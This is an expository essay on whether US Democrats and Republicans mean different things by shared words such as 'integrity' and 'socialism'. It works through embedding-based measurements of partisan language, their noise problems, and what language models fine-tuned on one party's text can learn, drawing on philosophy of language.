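# Partisan differences in word meaning and their effect on language models trained on one community's text

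## What it means to share a word but not its meaning

Democrats and Republicans in the US Congress both tell their constituents that they want to protect the integrity of elections, but they associate the word "integrity" with different ideas. In *Frankly Speaking*, Robinette, Barsky and colleagues (2026) compared 10,420 official e-mail newsletters that members of Congress sent between 2010 and 2025. In the 2024 newsletters, the expressions that Democrats used most like "integrity" included "ethical standards", "safeguarding" and "democratic process". For Republicans, they included "eligible citizens", "citizens vote" and the name of a bill to cut some federal election money for places that let noncitizens vote. Robinette and colleagues conclude that Democrats use "integrity" to mean protecting eligible voters' ability to cast a ballot, while Republicans use it to mean protecting elections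 from illegitimate ballots.

For most of the election terms they tracked, however, the gap between the parties was no wider than for other words of similar frequency, and "registration" was a close neighbour of "voter" for both parties in 14 of the 16 years. A Democrat and a Republican could also agree on what an honest election is and disagree only about what threatens it.

Do Democrats and Republicans mean different things by the same words, or do they mean the same things and hold different opinions about them? A language model is a program that learns to produce text by predicting the next word. If it is trained on one party's text, does it learn that party's meanings, and if so, how does that change its output?

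### Different words, different referents, different associations

A word's denotation is what it refers to, or the cases it applies to. Its connotation is the associations and the approval or disapproval it carries beyond that. "Innocent" and "naive" can describe the same person, but "naive" is a criticism. This example comes from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), which uses "connotation" slightly more narrowly, for emotions, opinions and evaluations. A partisan reading is how members of one political group typically understand a word's denotation, connotation or both.

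People who complain that the parties speak different languages often mean that they choose different words for the same thing. "Estate tax" and "death tax" name the same tax, and a politician who says "death tax" wants the audience to dislike it. *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?* (Webson, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the pair in its title as another example, and traces the puzzle such pairs raise back to the philosopher Gottlob Frege. If both phrases refer to the same people, then "undocumented workers are illegal aliens" is true in exactly the same circumstances as "undocumented workers are undocumented workers". Yet the first sentence would start an argument while the second is trivial, so there must be more to meaning than reference.

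Real pairs of terms rarely match this exactly. Even the textbook case is a little inexact, because someone without papers who has no job is not a worker. Chicago Booth's *How to Talk Like a Democrat (or a Republican)* lists "tax reform" and "tax breaks for the rich" as Republican and Democratic names for the same thing, although the Democratic name includes a claim about who benefits.

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, measured how much the parties' word choices differed in congressional speeches from 1873 to 2016. They imagined a listener who has no initial idea of the speaker's party, knows how often each party uses each two-word phrase, and hears one minute of speech. That listener would have guessed the party correctly about 54% of the time in 1873–75, barely better than chance. The figure rose to 57% by 1989–90 and 73% by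 2007–09. Most of the rise came from how the parties worded the same topics, and much less from which topics they chose. The turning point was the 1994 election, when the Republicans under Newt Gingrich took control of Congress and consultants such as Frank Luntz were working out which phrases persuade voters. Gentzkow and colleagues suspect that these new persuasion techniques drove the change, but they do not claim to have proved it.

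The study calculated the listener's guesses rather than asking people to guess. Speakers have so many phrases to choose from that one party will say some of them more often by chance, and a naive method counts these chance differences as partisanship. Such methods make the nineteenth century look as partisan as the present. Gentzkow and colleagues corrected for this, then checked the correction by assigning party labels to speakers at random. As expected, their measure fell to about one half, the value for blind guessing.

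Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün (2022), in *Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches*, found much the same curve with a method that places senators on a scale by their language alone, without using party labels. They found hardly any difference between the parties before the 1990s, then a rapid rise to a peak around 2010 and a slight fall. They used the same digitised speeches, so their result tests the method more than the data, but it makes the rise hard to dismiss as a statistical artefact.

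We can't learn much about the words the parties share from differences in which words they choose. A listener can guess a speaker's party from vocabulary even if everyone understands every word the same way. A Republican who hears "estate tax", for example, can know which tax the speaker means.

Two groups may use the same word to refer to different things. *When Words Divide* (Yitzchak, Lavie and Rabinovich, 2026) compared nearly five million posts and comments from 2008 to 2023 in four political forums on Reddit, two left-leaning and two right-leaning. On the right, the words used most similarly to "radicals" included "marxists", "leftists" and "progressives". On the left, they included "reactionaries", "antigovernment" and "islamist". "Anarchists" appeared on both lists. The two sides seem to apply the word to different people, though they may still agree about what makes someone a radical.

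A word's denotation may also be the same for both sides while its connotation differs. "Lockdown" is a plausible case from the same forums. Both sides used it like "quarantine" and "shutdowns", which suggests they meant the same stay-at-home orders. But the right-leaning list also has "draconian", "curfews" and "restrictions", while the left-leaning one has "precautions", "distancing" and "hospitalizations". One side seems to think first of the government and the other of the disease. Yitzchak and colleagues describe both "radicals" and "lockdown" as differences in connotation. That seems hasty for "radicals", since a disagreement about whom a word applies to can change whether a sentence is true.

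The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If two people use different words for the same tax, either of them can translate. If they apply the same word to different cases, they can talk past each other without noticing. If they agree on which cases the word covers but it evokes different feelings in them, they understand what the other is referring to, but a dictionary will not resolve their difference.

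Most of the evidence on partisan differences in word meaning comes from the United States, where two parties dominate and researchers can usually assign a speaker, a forum or a Twitter account to one side. Gentzkow and colleagues discuss related studies of party differences in speech in the British House of Commons and the Irish parliament. Findings about the two American parties may not apply to countries with more major parties.

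### How a language model gets meanings from text

A model trained only on text has no direct experience of taxes or voting, so it has to learn what such words mean from the words that occur near them. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate how this can work with the word "ongchoi". Someone who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic, that it is superb over rice, and that its leaves go well with salty sauces, will suspect that it is a leafy green vegetable, because people write similar things about spinach and chard. This inference relies on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. The linguist Zellig Harris, one of the people who proposed it in the 1950s, thought that the difference in meaning between two words corresponds roughly "to the amount of difference in their environments".

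Researchers can turn this idea into numbers by counting how often other words appear within a few words of a given word in a large body of text. In Jurafsky and Martin's counts from Wikipedia, "pie" appears near "cherry" 442 times and near "strawberry" 60 times, but near "digital" only 5 times; "computer" appears near "digital" 1,670 times and near "cherry" twice. Words with similar lists of counts tend to have similar meanings. Each list is a simple word embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a word and is computed from the words around it. In practice, researchers mostly use shorter lists, which a program adjusts bit by bit until they predict neighbouring words well. Robinette and colleagues used 50 numbers per word, and Yitzchak and colleagues used 300.

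Boleda (2026), in *Distributional Semantics*, describes the hypothesis that similarity in meaning causes similarity in use, which researchers rely on to infer meaning from use. But differences in use can have causes other than differences in meaning. Two people who understand "lockdown" identically will write different sentences about it if one of them hates lockdowns. When Webson and colleagues built embeddings from partisan news articles, the phrases nearest to "government-run healthcare" and "economic stimulus" clustered as strongly by party as by policy. An ordinary embedding mixes denotation and connotation in a single list of numbers.

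Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, start from something similar. The lowest layer holds an embedding for each word or piece of a word, and the layers above combine these so that "mouse" can be represented differently in a sentence about cheese and a sentence about computers. Training repeats one step an enormous number of times. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model's numbers slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next.

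Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, explain why this exercise teaches a language model something about meaning, at least in a simplified mathematical model of training. Their explanation uses a large grid with a row for each word and a column for each context, and a mark wherever that word follows that context in the training text. The language model never builds this grid, but its embeddings come to reflect the main patterns in it, and the strongest patterns emerge first. In one small example, every sentence had the form "The organism that [does something] is [a name]". The embeddings separated animals from plants, and then mammals from other animals, though no one had supplied those categories. If the strongest patterns in a text are partisan, the same process should pick them up too.

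A base model is a language model trained this way on broad text and not yet adapted to one group. Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a smaller, chosen body of text. It uses the same exercise, so the model keeps much of what it learned about English and the world while its predictions shift towards the new text. A community language model is trained or fine-tuned on a single group's text so that its writing or judgments resemble that group's.

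### A toy example

Suppose that each party's entire output consisted of two sentences. The Democrats write:

- Integrity requires access for voters.
- Integrity requires access to ballots.

The Republicans write:

- Integrity requires verification of voters.
- Integrity requires verification of citizenship.

Leave out the small words and count what appears in the same sentence as "integrity":

| | requires | access | verification | voters | ballots | citizenship |
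|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "integrity", Democratic text | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "integrity", Republican text | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The usual way to compare two such rows is cosine similarity, which for counts runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same proportions throughout). To calculate it, we multiply the rows entry by entry and add the results, which gives 2 × 2 for "requires" plus 1 × 1 for "voters", or 5. We then divide by the product of the two rows' lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, here √10 for each row, so the similarity is 5/(√10 × √10) = 0.5. The semantic divergence of "integrity" between the two groups is one minus this figure, also 0.5.

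A base language model trained on all four sentences should give "access" and "verification" a probability of one half each after "Integrity requires". In training, the penalty for a prediction is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word, so here the penalty is about 0.69. Fine-tuning the model on the Democratic sentences alone can lower it. "Access" is now always correct, so training pushes its probability towards 1 and the penalty towards 0. Fine-tuning on the Republican sentences does the same for "verification". Each fine-tuned model will then complete the sentence with its own party's word, even though nothing in its training identifies the parties.

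It is unclear what each model has learned about the word "integrity." The word may mean access in one party and verification in the other, or both parties may use it to mean that the result reflects the lawful votes but disagree about what this requires. One could try to find out by asking each side whether an election with easy access and no citizenship checks could have integrity. The four sentences do not contain the answer, and a model can predict every word of them perfectly without being able to answer the question.

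Real text can hide disagreement as well as exaggerate it, since people who contradict each other often use the same words. Robinette and colleagues found that the parties' uses of "stolen" were almost at their closest in 2021, when Democrats were denying that the 2020 election had been stolen and Republicans were either asserting or denying it.

### Where the question comes from

The idea that a model might inherit a party's understanding of words draws on research about people. Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the tweets of each party's supporters. Their 2022 paper, *CommunityLM*, cites a 2017 psychology study by Ping Li and colleagues as showing that partisanship "makes reliable predictions about an individual's word understanding". In Penn State's announcement of the study, *Sad! Drifting word meanings may be creating two different political languages*, Li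 called the situation "worse than speaking two different languages", because people who hear a language they do not know at least realise that they have not understood.

Jiang and colleagues used the citation as background. They tested whether their models could predict which party felt more warmly towards various politicians and social groups. A model could do well on that test even if it represented every word's meaning exactly as the other party's model does. So there are two separate claims to check: that party predicts how people understand words, and that a model trained on a party's text learns the meanings its members use.

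## When a difference in use is a difference in meaning

The four toy sentences about integrity are consistent with two explanations. The parties may have different concepts, or they may share one concept and hold different beliefs about the world. Much real text is also consistent with both. Philosophers were debating how to tell these explanations apart long before word embeddings existed, and how we should interpret most measurements of partisan language depends on which philosophers are right.

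### The case that use fixes meaning

The idea that use fixes meaning is most plausible when two people agree about all the facts. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, borrow an example from sports radio, where people argued over whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the twentieth century's greatest athletes. Everyone knew how fast the horse had run and what it had won. Suppose one speaker consistently applies "athlete" to animals and another never does. Their beliefs about the horse don't explain the difference, so Plunkett and Sundell find it natural to conclude that the two speakers mean different things by "athlete".

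Plunkett and Sundell argue that people can disagree without sharing a meaning, because they can disagree about things that they convey without literally stating them. Suppose someone says that a helium nucleus has one proton, and someone else replies that it has two. On a common account of number words, both statements are literally true, since anything with two protons also has one. The speakers still disagree, because the first has conveyed that there is exactly one. This argument is a reply to the many philosophers who have inferred a shared meaning from a real disagreement. Their usual objection is that these people plainly disagree, yet would have nothing to argue about if one meant an outstanding competitor of any species and the other meant an outstanding human competitor, since both would then have said something true.

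Someone who calls the racehorse Secretariat an athlete conveys that people ought to use the word in a way that covers horses. When people argue over how to use a word by using it, Plunkett and Sundell call the argument a metalinguistic negotiation. Suppose two people disagree about whether waterboarding is torture. One follows the United Nations and defines torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. The other follows a former practice of the US Justice Department and requires pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent loss of a significant bodily function. Both may be speaking truly by their own definitions, but neither wants to give up the word, because people condemn what they call torture. Plunkett and Sundell add that someone addressing a political rally has a tactical reason to refuse a neutral paraphrase, since the audience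 already has feelings about the word.

If this is right, a heated argument between the parties is no evidence either way about whether they share a concept. Plunkett and Sundell treat a speaker's usage as strong evidence of meaning, but think other facts, such as the usage of the speaker's wider community, might outweigh it. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, is more sceptical and argues that negotiating over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values.

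### The case for a shared concept

Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that people can share a concept and still disagree endlessly about how to apply it. He imagined a bowling game with no points and no judges, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. One team relies on speed and another on direction, and each team's supporters call their own side "the champions". Their reasons differ, but they would not be arguing unless they thought the teams were playing the same game.

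An essentially contested concept credits something with an achievement that people value. The achievement has several parts, which people can rank differently, and what it requires can change unpredictably with circumstances. Each side also knows that others dispute its use of the concept and partly understands their criteria. "Democracy" is one of Gallie's examples. Some people take it to mean above all that a majority can choose and remove governments. Others put first every citizen's equal chance to reach a position of leadership, or citizens' continuous participation in political life.

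Gallie saw that a critic could say the people in such a dispute are using one word for two different concepts and are wrong to think they share one. To exclude such cases, he added two further conditions. First, all sides must derive their use of the word from an exemplar whose authority they accept. For "democracy", the exemplar is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. Second, it must be plausible that the competition between the sides sustains or develops what the exemplar achieved. Gallie was unsure whether "democracy" meets the second condition, because arguing over the word might only inflame existing conflicts.

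"Integrity", as members of Congress apply it to elections, fits this account fairly well. Both parties approve of it, and they may share a single ideal that includes access for eligible voters and the exclusion of illegitimate ballots, but rank those parts differently. Even then, embeddings of "integrity" would differ between the parties.

A different argument for shared concepts starts from people who misunderstand a word. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, describes a patient who has many true beliefs about arthritis but tells a doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge describes the patient as having had a false belief about arthritis, rather than a true belief about some other condition that he privately called "arthritis".

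Burge then changes only the patient's community. The patient has the same body and experiences, and hears and says the same words, but physicians, lexicographers and informed laymen there also apply "arthritis" to various ailments outside the joints. In that community the word does not mean arthritis, so the patient who says it is not expressing a belief about arthritis. Since nothing inside him is different, the difference in what he thinks must come from the people around him.

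A voter who calls every government programme socialism might likewise have the same concept of socialism as everyone else but be mistaken about it. In *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, McKinsey denies that Burge's example shows that all beliefs depend on social surroundings in this way. But this reading of the voter requires only that people sometimes use political words with the meaning their community gives them.

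### Whose usage counts?

Burge's patient lives in one community and accepts its doctors and dictionaries as authorities. Partisans may not share authorities. If Democrats and Republicans defer to the same dictionaries, courts and economists on the word "socialism", then it has one public meaning, and a party that departs from that meaning is misapplying the word. But if each party has its own authorities and its own settled usage, the parties resemble Burge's two communities, and his argument supports the conclusion that they mean different things by the word. Burge gives a reason to think that communities fix meanings, but the arthritis case does not show where one community ends and another begins.

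How people respond to correction would be some evidence of whether they mean something different by a word. The patient accepts the correction as soon as the doctor explains. Someone who looks up "socialism" and says "then I was wrong" is also deferring to the wider community, but someone who says that the other side has captured the dictionary is not. Counts of neighbouring words are very little help in predicting which response a person would give.

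We can study how partisans understand a word without first deciding whose understanding is correct. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) starts from a dispute that the philosopher William James described. A man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so as to keep the tree between them. Everyone agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved, but they disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being to its north, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, then behind it.

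Chalmers then supposes that both speakers defer to a community that uses "go round" in only one of these ways. By Burge's reasoning, they now mean the same thing by the phrase, and one of them is wrong. But their dispute is as pointless as before, because it comes from different beliefs about what the phrase means and ends once they settle that. Chalmers therefore counts a dispute as verbal, in a broad sense, if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means, even if the word has a single correct meaning. Similarly, Democrats and Republicans can have different partisan readings of "socialism" even if one dictionary entry is right for both.

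Chalmers also discusses the philosopher Eli Hirsch's test for whether a dispute between two speakers is verbal. The test uses two imaginary communities, one where everyone talks exactly as the first speaker does and one where everyone talks like the second. The dispute is verbal if each speaker, correctly interpreted, would be telling the truth in their own community's language. A community language model approximates such a community because it learns from people on one side. A fine-tuned model is a weaker approximation because it has also learned from everyone else's text.

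### "Socialism" and public health care

Ann and Ben, two invented partisans, are discussing a proposal for the government to insure everyone and use taxes to pay private doctors and hospitals. Ann says, "This is socialism." Ben says, "No, it isn't." Finding out how many real partisans resemble them would take surveys.

Gallie's account does not fit Ann and Ben's argument well, because they are not competing for a title they both value and they have no common exemplar to live up to. Two socialists might compete over whose programme is true socialism, but Ann means the word as a criticism and Ben hears it as one.

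Chalmers's test is to bar the disputed word and see whether a dispute remains. Ann and Ben may no longer say "socialism" or use an agreed synonym. They look for some other sentence on which they disagree, where agreeing about that sentence would bring them to agree about the original one. If they find one that is not itself a quarrel over words, their dispute was at least partly about something else. Several things might happen:

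- Ann says that the government will end up owning the hospitals, and Ben says that it won't. Both would call the plan socialism if it led to public ownership, and neither would if it did not. They share a concept and disagree about the plan's effects.
- They agree about the effects, but Ann thinks it wrong to tax people for other people's health care and Ben doesn't. This is a real dispute about values. Whether it explains the dispute over the word depends on what Ann would say if she came to like the plan. If she would stop calling it socialism, the word was partly expressing her disapproval. If she would go on calling it socialism and add that some socialism is fine, her disapproval was a separate matter.
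- They agree about the effects and the merits, and still disagree about the label. Their dispute is then wholly verbal. Perhaps Ann calls any large tax-funded service socialism, while Ben reserves the word for government ownership of industry.

Chalmers suggests replacing a word like this with numbered versions. Socialism-1 could be government ownership of industry, and socialism-2 any large tax-funded government service. Ann and Ben can agree that the plan is socialism-2 and not socialism-1. They may then find a more useful question to argue about, such as whether countries that adopt socialism-2 tend to slide into socialism-1. Most political arguments probably mix a disagreement about words with one about facts or values. Chalmers calls these partly verbal disputes.

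Even a wholly verbal dispute may be worth having. Chalmers points out that whether a community counts an act as "torture" or "terrorism" can seriously affect attitudes towards it. If enough voters dislike anything called socialism, the label could defeat Ann and Ben's plan, whatever they mean by the word.

The test requires two people to talk patiently with each other. A researcher with a thousand respondents can instead ask each of them to define the word, sort some cases by whether it applies, and say what they associate with it.

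Definitions are the easiest evidence of meaning to collect and probably the least reliable, because people often cannot state the rule they follow. Ann, for example, may repeat a slogan when asked what socialism is. In one of Chalmers's examples, a speaker believes that "lie" covers any false statement and so accuses Sue of lying, although Sue believed what she said. After thinking about what lying is, the speaker withdraws the accusation. If asked to define "lie" at the start, this speaker would have given the wrong definition.

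Asking people which cases a word applies to gets closer to its denotation, provided that the researcher fixes the facts of each case. Two people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson killed his ex-wife will disagree about whether he is a "murderer", but, as Chalmers notes, they may agree entirely about what the word means. Similarly, if Ann and Ben are asked about "the Democrats' health plan", their answers will reflect their beliefs about that plan. It is better to describe the cases fully: a government that owns the hospitals and employs the doctors, one that insures everyone but leaves the hospitals private, one that subsidises private insurance, and a town with a tax-funded fire brigade. If Ann and Ben accept the same description and still sort the case differently, their beliefs about the case are much less likely to be the explanation.

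Associations are evidence of connotation. When they hear the word, Ann may think of bread queues and Ben of Danish nurseries, even if they would apply it to exactly the same cases. So a difference in associations cannot show that they apply the word to different things.

### Splitting an embedding in two

An ordinary embedding does not distinguish between these answers. Similar attitudes can even make words with different referents look alike, as when a comparison of partisan comments pairs "KKK" with "BLM". Webson and colleagues tried to separate denotation from connotation.

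They used the speaker's party as a measurable stand-in for connotation or, in a collection of news articles, the publisher's political leaning. They used the subject under discussion as the stand-in for denotation. To identify the subject, they searched congressional speeches from 1981 to 2011 for the short titles of bills, and assumed that a speech naming a bill and the three speeches after it were about that bill. This gave them about 380,000 sentences, which they labelled with one of 1,029 bills or one of 41 policy topics.

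They then trained a network to turn each word's embedding into a denotation version and a connotation version. To make the denotation version, the network works with one classifier that tries to guess the topic and against another that tries to guess the party. It adjusts the embedding to reduce the sum of two penalties:

L = σ(topic error) + σ(distance of the party guess from an even split)

Here σ is a function that keeps each penalty below 1. The total is lowest when the embedding reveals the topic but the second classifier does no better than chance. The connotation version swaps the two classifiers' roles. A further penalty applies when the original embedding can't be reconstructed from the two versions together, which keeps the network from discarding everything except the labels.

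To check the result, Webson and colleagues took words that one party used more than 70% of the time and looked at the ten nearest neighbours of each. They counted how many neighbours belonged to the same topic as the word, and how many to the same party, assigning every word to the topic and party that used it most. With the 41 topic labels, the averages were:

| Embedding | Neighbours from the same topic | Neighbours from the same party |
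|---|---|---|
| Original | 35% | 76% |
| Denotation version | 53% | 59% |
| Connotation version | 7% | 98% |

The separation worked, though not completely. The method did much worse on congressional speeches without topic labels, where the network had to use the ability to predict surrounding words as a stand-in for denotation. In that case, the share of same-party neighbours in the denotation version stayed at 71%.

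Webson and colleagues also tested pairs of phrases that they took to have the same denotation and opposite connotations. Each pair should move closer together in the denotation version and further apart in the connotation version. "Estate tax" and "death tax" did so. With topic labels, their cosine similarity rose from 0.89 to 0.97 in the denotation version and fell to 0.05 in the connotation version. "Undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" moved the wrong way in both versions. "Socialized medicine" and "single-payer", which are close to Ann and Ben's argument, appeared only in the tests without topic labels. In congressional speeches, they moved apart in both versions, although they should have moved closer together in the denotation version. In the news articles, they moved in the right directions, but by no more than 0.03.

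In a search engine test using ordinary embeddings, 57% of the articles returned for right-leaning queries came from right-leaning outlets. With the denotation version, the results were almost evenly balanced. But Webson and colleagues also judged the relevance of the top ten results for a sample of ten queries, and the share of relevant articles fell from 78% with ordinary embeddings to 37% with the denotation version. Some of the balance may therefore have come from returning articles that had little to do with the query.

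The design has a more basic limit for studying partisan meaning, which is that both parties share one embedding for each word. The method can therefore show that "death tax" is a Republican phrase about the same subject as "estate tax", but not that Ann and Ben apply "socialism" to different things. If they did, the difference would follow party lines, and a method that equates connotation with party would tend to classify it as connotation. A topic is also a crude substitute for a referent, since a tax cut and a tax rise belong to the same topic.

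The same problem arises with language models. Fine-tuning on one party's text changes a model's embedding of "socialism", the numbers that represent the word, but the change could reflect a new definition, a new attitude or a new set of subjects that tend to come up alongside the word. Measuring how far the embedding has moved does not distinguish between these possibilities. Asking the model the questions one would ask Ann and Ben is more informative.

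### What each view predicts

Suppose that researchers take two copies of the same base model and fine-tune one on Democratic text and the other on Republican text. They ask both models for opinions about public health care, a definition of "socialism", judgements about fully described cases, and associations. If the models learn what their training texts have to teach, the two views predict different results:

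| What the researchers compare | If the parties differ only in belief | If the parties differ in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions about policies | Different | Probably different |
| Definitions of the word | The same | Different |
| Judgements about fully described cases | The same | Different |
| Associations and approval | May differ | May differ |

"Meaning" in the last column is denotation. If the parties attach different connotations to a word but apply it to the same cases, the models should give different associations but the same case judgements. Different opinions or associations therefore don't show which of the two columns is right, so the case judgements are the main evidence.

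If models fine-tuned on different parties' text gave the same definitions, the result would be hard to interpret. The base model has already learned from dictionaries, encyclopaedias and both parties' text, so a modest amount of fine-tuning on one party's text may not change its definition of "socialism", even if that party's members would define the word differently. Researchers would need to show that the same amount of fine-tuning can change a definition when the training text clearly uses a word in a new way.

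Differences in how models judge particular cases could mislead too. If the Republican text often calls a certain health plan socialism, a model may answer "yes" to any question about health care and socialism without having learned a broader rule for using the word. One check is to ask about cases that the training text never discusses, such as a publicly owned steelworks or a tax-funded orchestra. If Ann's side calls any large tax-funded service socialism, a model that has learned that side's meaning should apply the word to the orchestra.

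## Comparing the texts that each side writes

Most of the evidence that Democrats and Republicans mean different things by the same words comes from text alone. Researchers collect what each side wrote or said, train an embedding of each word on each side's text, and measure the distance between the two embeddings. The method is inexpensive, covers thousands of words, and captures how people normally talk. But it produces a distance for every word, even words that both sides use in the same way, so a distance means little until we know how large it would have been without any partisan difference.

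### From two bodies of text to one number

Embeddings trained on Democratic newsletters cannot be compared directly with embeddings trained on Republican ones. Training starts from random numbers, so the same arrangement of words can come out rotated differently each time. Enggaard, Lohse and colleagues (2023) explain in *Dialectograms* that even two sets trained on the same text will contain different numbers, though the distances between words may be the same.

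The researcher therefore turns one map until it fits the other as closely as possible, a step called orthogonal Procrustes alignment. If x is a word's vector (its list of numbers) in the Republican set and y is its vector in the Democratic set, the program looks for the rotation Q that minimises the total mismatch

Σ ‖Qx − y‖²

where the sum runs over words that both sides use. The program may turn the map or flip it over but may not stretch it, so the distances between words on the same map stay as they were. Robinette and colleagues fitted the rotation on all the words that the two parties' newsletters shared in a given year. KhudaBukhsh, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *We Don't Speak the Same Language*, used only very common words such as "the" and "of", because they wanted fixed points that were politically neutral.

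Here is an invented example with just two numbers per word:

| | Democratic vector | Republican vector, as trained | Republican vector, after a quarter turn clockwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "school" | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| "road" | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| "freedom" | (1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Every vector here has length 1, so the cosine similarity is the sum of the products. Before alignment, the similarity of the two vectors for "school" is 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so their distance is 1 even though the parties use the word identically. With "school" and "road" as the fixed points, a quarter turn makes both match exactly. The vectors for "freedom" still differ after the turn, with a similarity of 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the word's semantic divergence is 1 − 0.6 = 0.40.

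Yitzchak and colleagues avoided the rotation by tagging words before training. They changed every "patriot" to "patriot_R" in a right-leaning forum and to "patriot_D" in a left-leaning one, and did the same for 849 other political words. Then they trained a single set of embeddings on all the comments. Both versions of a word end up in the same space because most of the words around them have no tags. But when two tagged words often occur together, the tags can add distance between the two versions of each word. For example, "leftist_R" and "leftist_D" count as different neighbours of "radicals" even if both sides write the same sentences.

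### How far apart are two halves of one party?

Now the researcher splits the Democratic newsletters at random into two halves, trains embeddings on each half and aligns them. The vector for "freedom" is (1, 0) in one half and (0.65, 0.76) in the other. The vectors' similarity is 0.65, so their distance is 0.35. Because the split was random, this distance comes from the halves containing different sentences, not from a difference in what the word means. If chance alone can produce 0.35, a distance of 0.40 between the parties is weak evidence that they use the word differently.

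The 0.35 is a rough estimate of the noise floor. Half of a party's text gives noisier embeddings than all of it, so every set of embeddings in the comparison should be trained on the same amount of text. The researcher should also repeat the random split many times. If the halves differ by 0.28 to 0.42, a difference of 0.40 between the parties could easily be noise. If the halves always differ by 0.34 to 0.36, the parties probably do use the word a little differently.

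Measured distances within one party can be large. Robinette and colleagues compared each party's use of 16 election terms in one year with its use of them in the next, and found an average distance of 0.53 for Democrats and 0.52 for Republicans. Some of this may reflect real changes in use, but they warn that retraining alone moves a word some distance even when its use hasn't changed.

Noise alone produces larger distances between embeddings for rare words than for common ones. Enggaard and colleagues compared about 512,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/Democrats with about 577,000 from r/Republican, all from 2011 to 2022. Across 5,738 words, the rarer a word was, the further apart its embeddings from the two forums tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.51). They thought it unlikely that rarity makes a word partisan and suspected that the embedding models caused the correlation. They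 tried to remove the effect but failed. The 25 words with the largest distances include "gingrich" and "keystone", the name of a disputed oil pipeline, but also "airline", "captain" and "cough".

Cosine distance does pick up real differences in use. Enggaard and colleagues took a copy of the r/Republican text and swapped pairs of words in it, some rarely and others most of the time. Of the measures they tried, cosine distance recovered the amount of swapping best. But when they ranked real words by three measures, including a new one that depends much less on word frequency, only six words made the top 25 on more than one list, and none made all three. So whether a word ranks among the most partisan in a body of text depends partly on the researcher's choice of measure.

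The amount of text matters even more than I would expect from the invented example, as the largest of these comparisons shows.

KhudaBukhsh and colleagues collected 86.6 million comments that about 6.5 million people left on the YouTube videos of four American news networks between 2014 and July 2020. They treated each network's commenters as speakers of a separate language and translated between these languages. To translate a word from CNN to Fox News, they rotated its vector into the Fox commenters' embedding space and looked up the nearest word there. Since both groups write English, most words should translate to themselves.

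In the 2020 comments, 90.2% of the 5,000 commonest words did so between CNN and Fox News, and 94.2% did so between CNN and MSNBC, whose audience leans further left. Then KhudaBukhsh and colleagues added One America News Network (OANN), a smaller conservative channel with far fewer comments, and cut the other networks' text down to match:

| Share of words that translate to themselves, 2020 | CNN to MSNBC | CNN to Fox News |
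|---|---|---|
| Three networks, more text each | 94.2% | 90.2% |
| Four networks, text cut to OANN's amount | 62.0% | 61.1% |

Measured similarity was four percentage points lower for an opposing audience than for a politically similar one. Using less text lowered it by about 30 points and shrank the gap between the two audiences' scores to less than one point. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues used the same amount of text for every network within each comparison, so we can fairly rank the networks by similarity. But we can learn very little from a figure like 61% about how differently two groups speak unless we also know how much text it was based on.

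### Large numbers without a noise floor

In *Same Words, Different Meanings*, Ding, Horning and Rho (2023) analyzed 2.1 million speaker turns from the closed captions of CNN and Fox News from 2010 to 2020. Each turn contained one of nine keywords, such as "police", "racism" and "health care". They used BERT, a language model that gives each occurrence of a word an embedding based on the rest of the sentence. For each keyword and year, they paired every CNN occurrence with every Fox occurrence and averaged the cosine distances between their embeddings. The average for "police" rose from 0.119 in 2014 to 0.574 in 2020, the highest for any keyword. The average for "health care" rose from 0.076 in 2010 to 0.496 in 2018.

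An average of this kind can be high even if the channels are identical. Imagine that both channels use "police" half the time in crime reports, where its embedding is (1, 0), and half the time in reports on protests, where it is (0, 1). Two occurrences from the same kind of report are at distance 0, and two from different kinds are at distance 1. Half of the CNN–Fox pairs are mixed, so the average is 0.5. Comparing CNN with itself would give 0.5 as well, and so would comparing Fox with itself. A better score would subtract the average distance within the channels from the distance between them:

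score = D(CNN, Fox) − ½ [D(CNN, CNN) + D(Fox, Fox)]

In the imaginary case, this is 0, as it should be. Ding and colleagues do not report comparing a channel with itself. Police were in the news for many reasons in 2020, so some of the rise may come from both channels using the word "police" in more varied contexts.

CNN and Fox talked about the police differently that year. Ding and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the channel from what a speaker said, and it was right 75.3% of the time on average across six topics and 82.6% of the time for the police. Words that pointed towards Fox included "seattle", "portland", "riots" and "crime", while "racial", "hands" and "understand" pointed towards CNN. Each word received a single score, positive for CNN and negative for Fox, so no word could appear in both channels' top ten. The lack of overlap between those lists, which Ding and colleagues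 stress, therefore follows from the scoring method. The differences in wording also don't show that the channels meant different things by "police", because a presenter who talks about the police in Portland can mean the same by the word as one who talks about the police and race.

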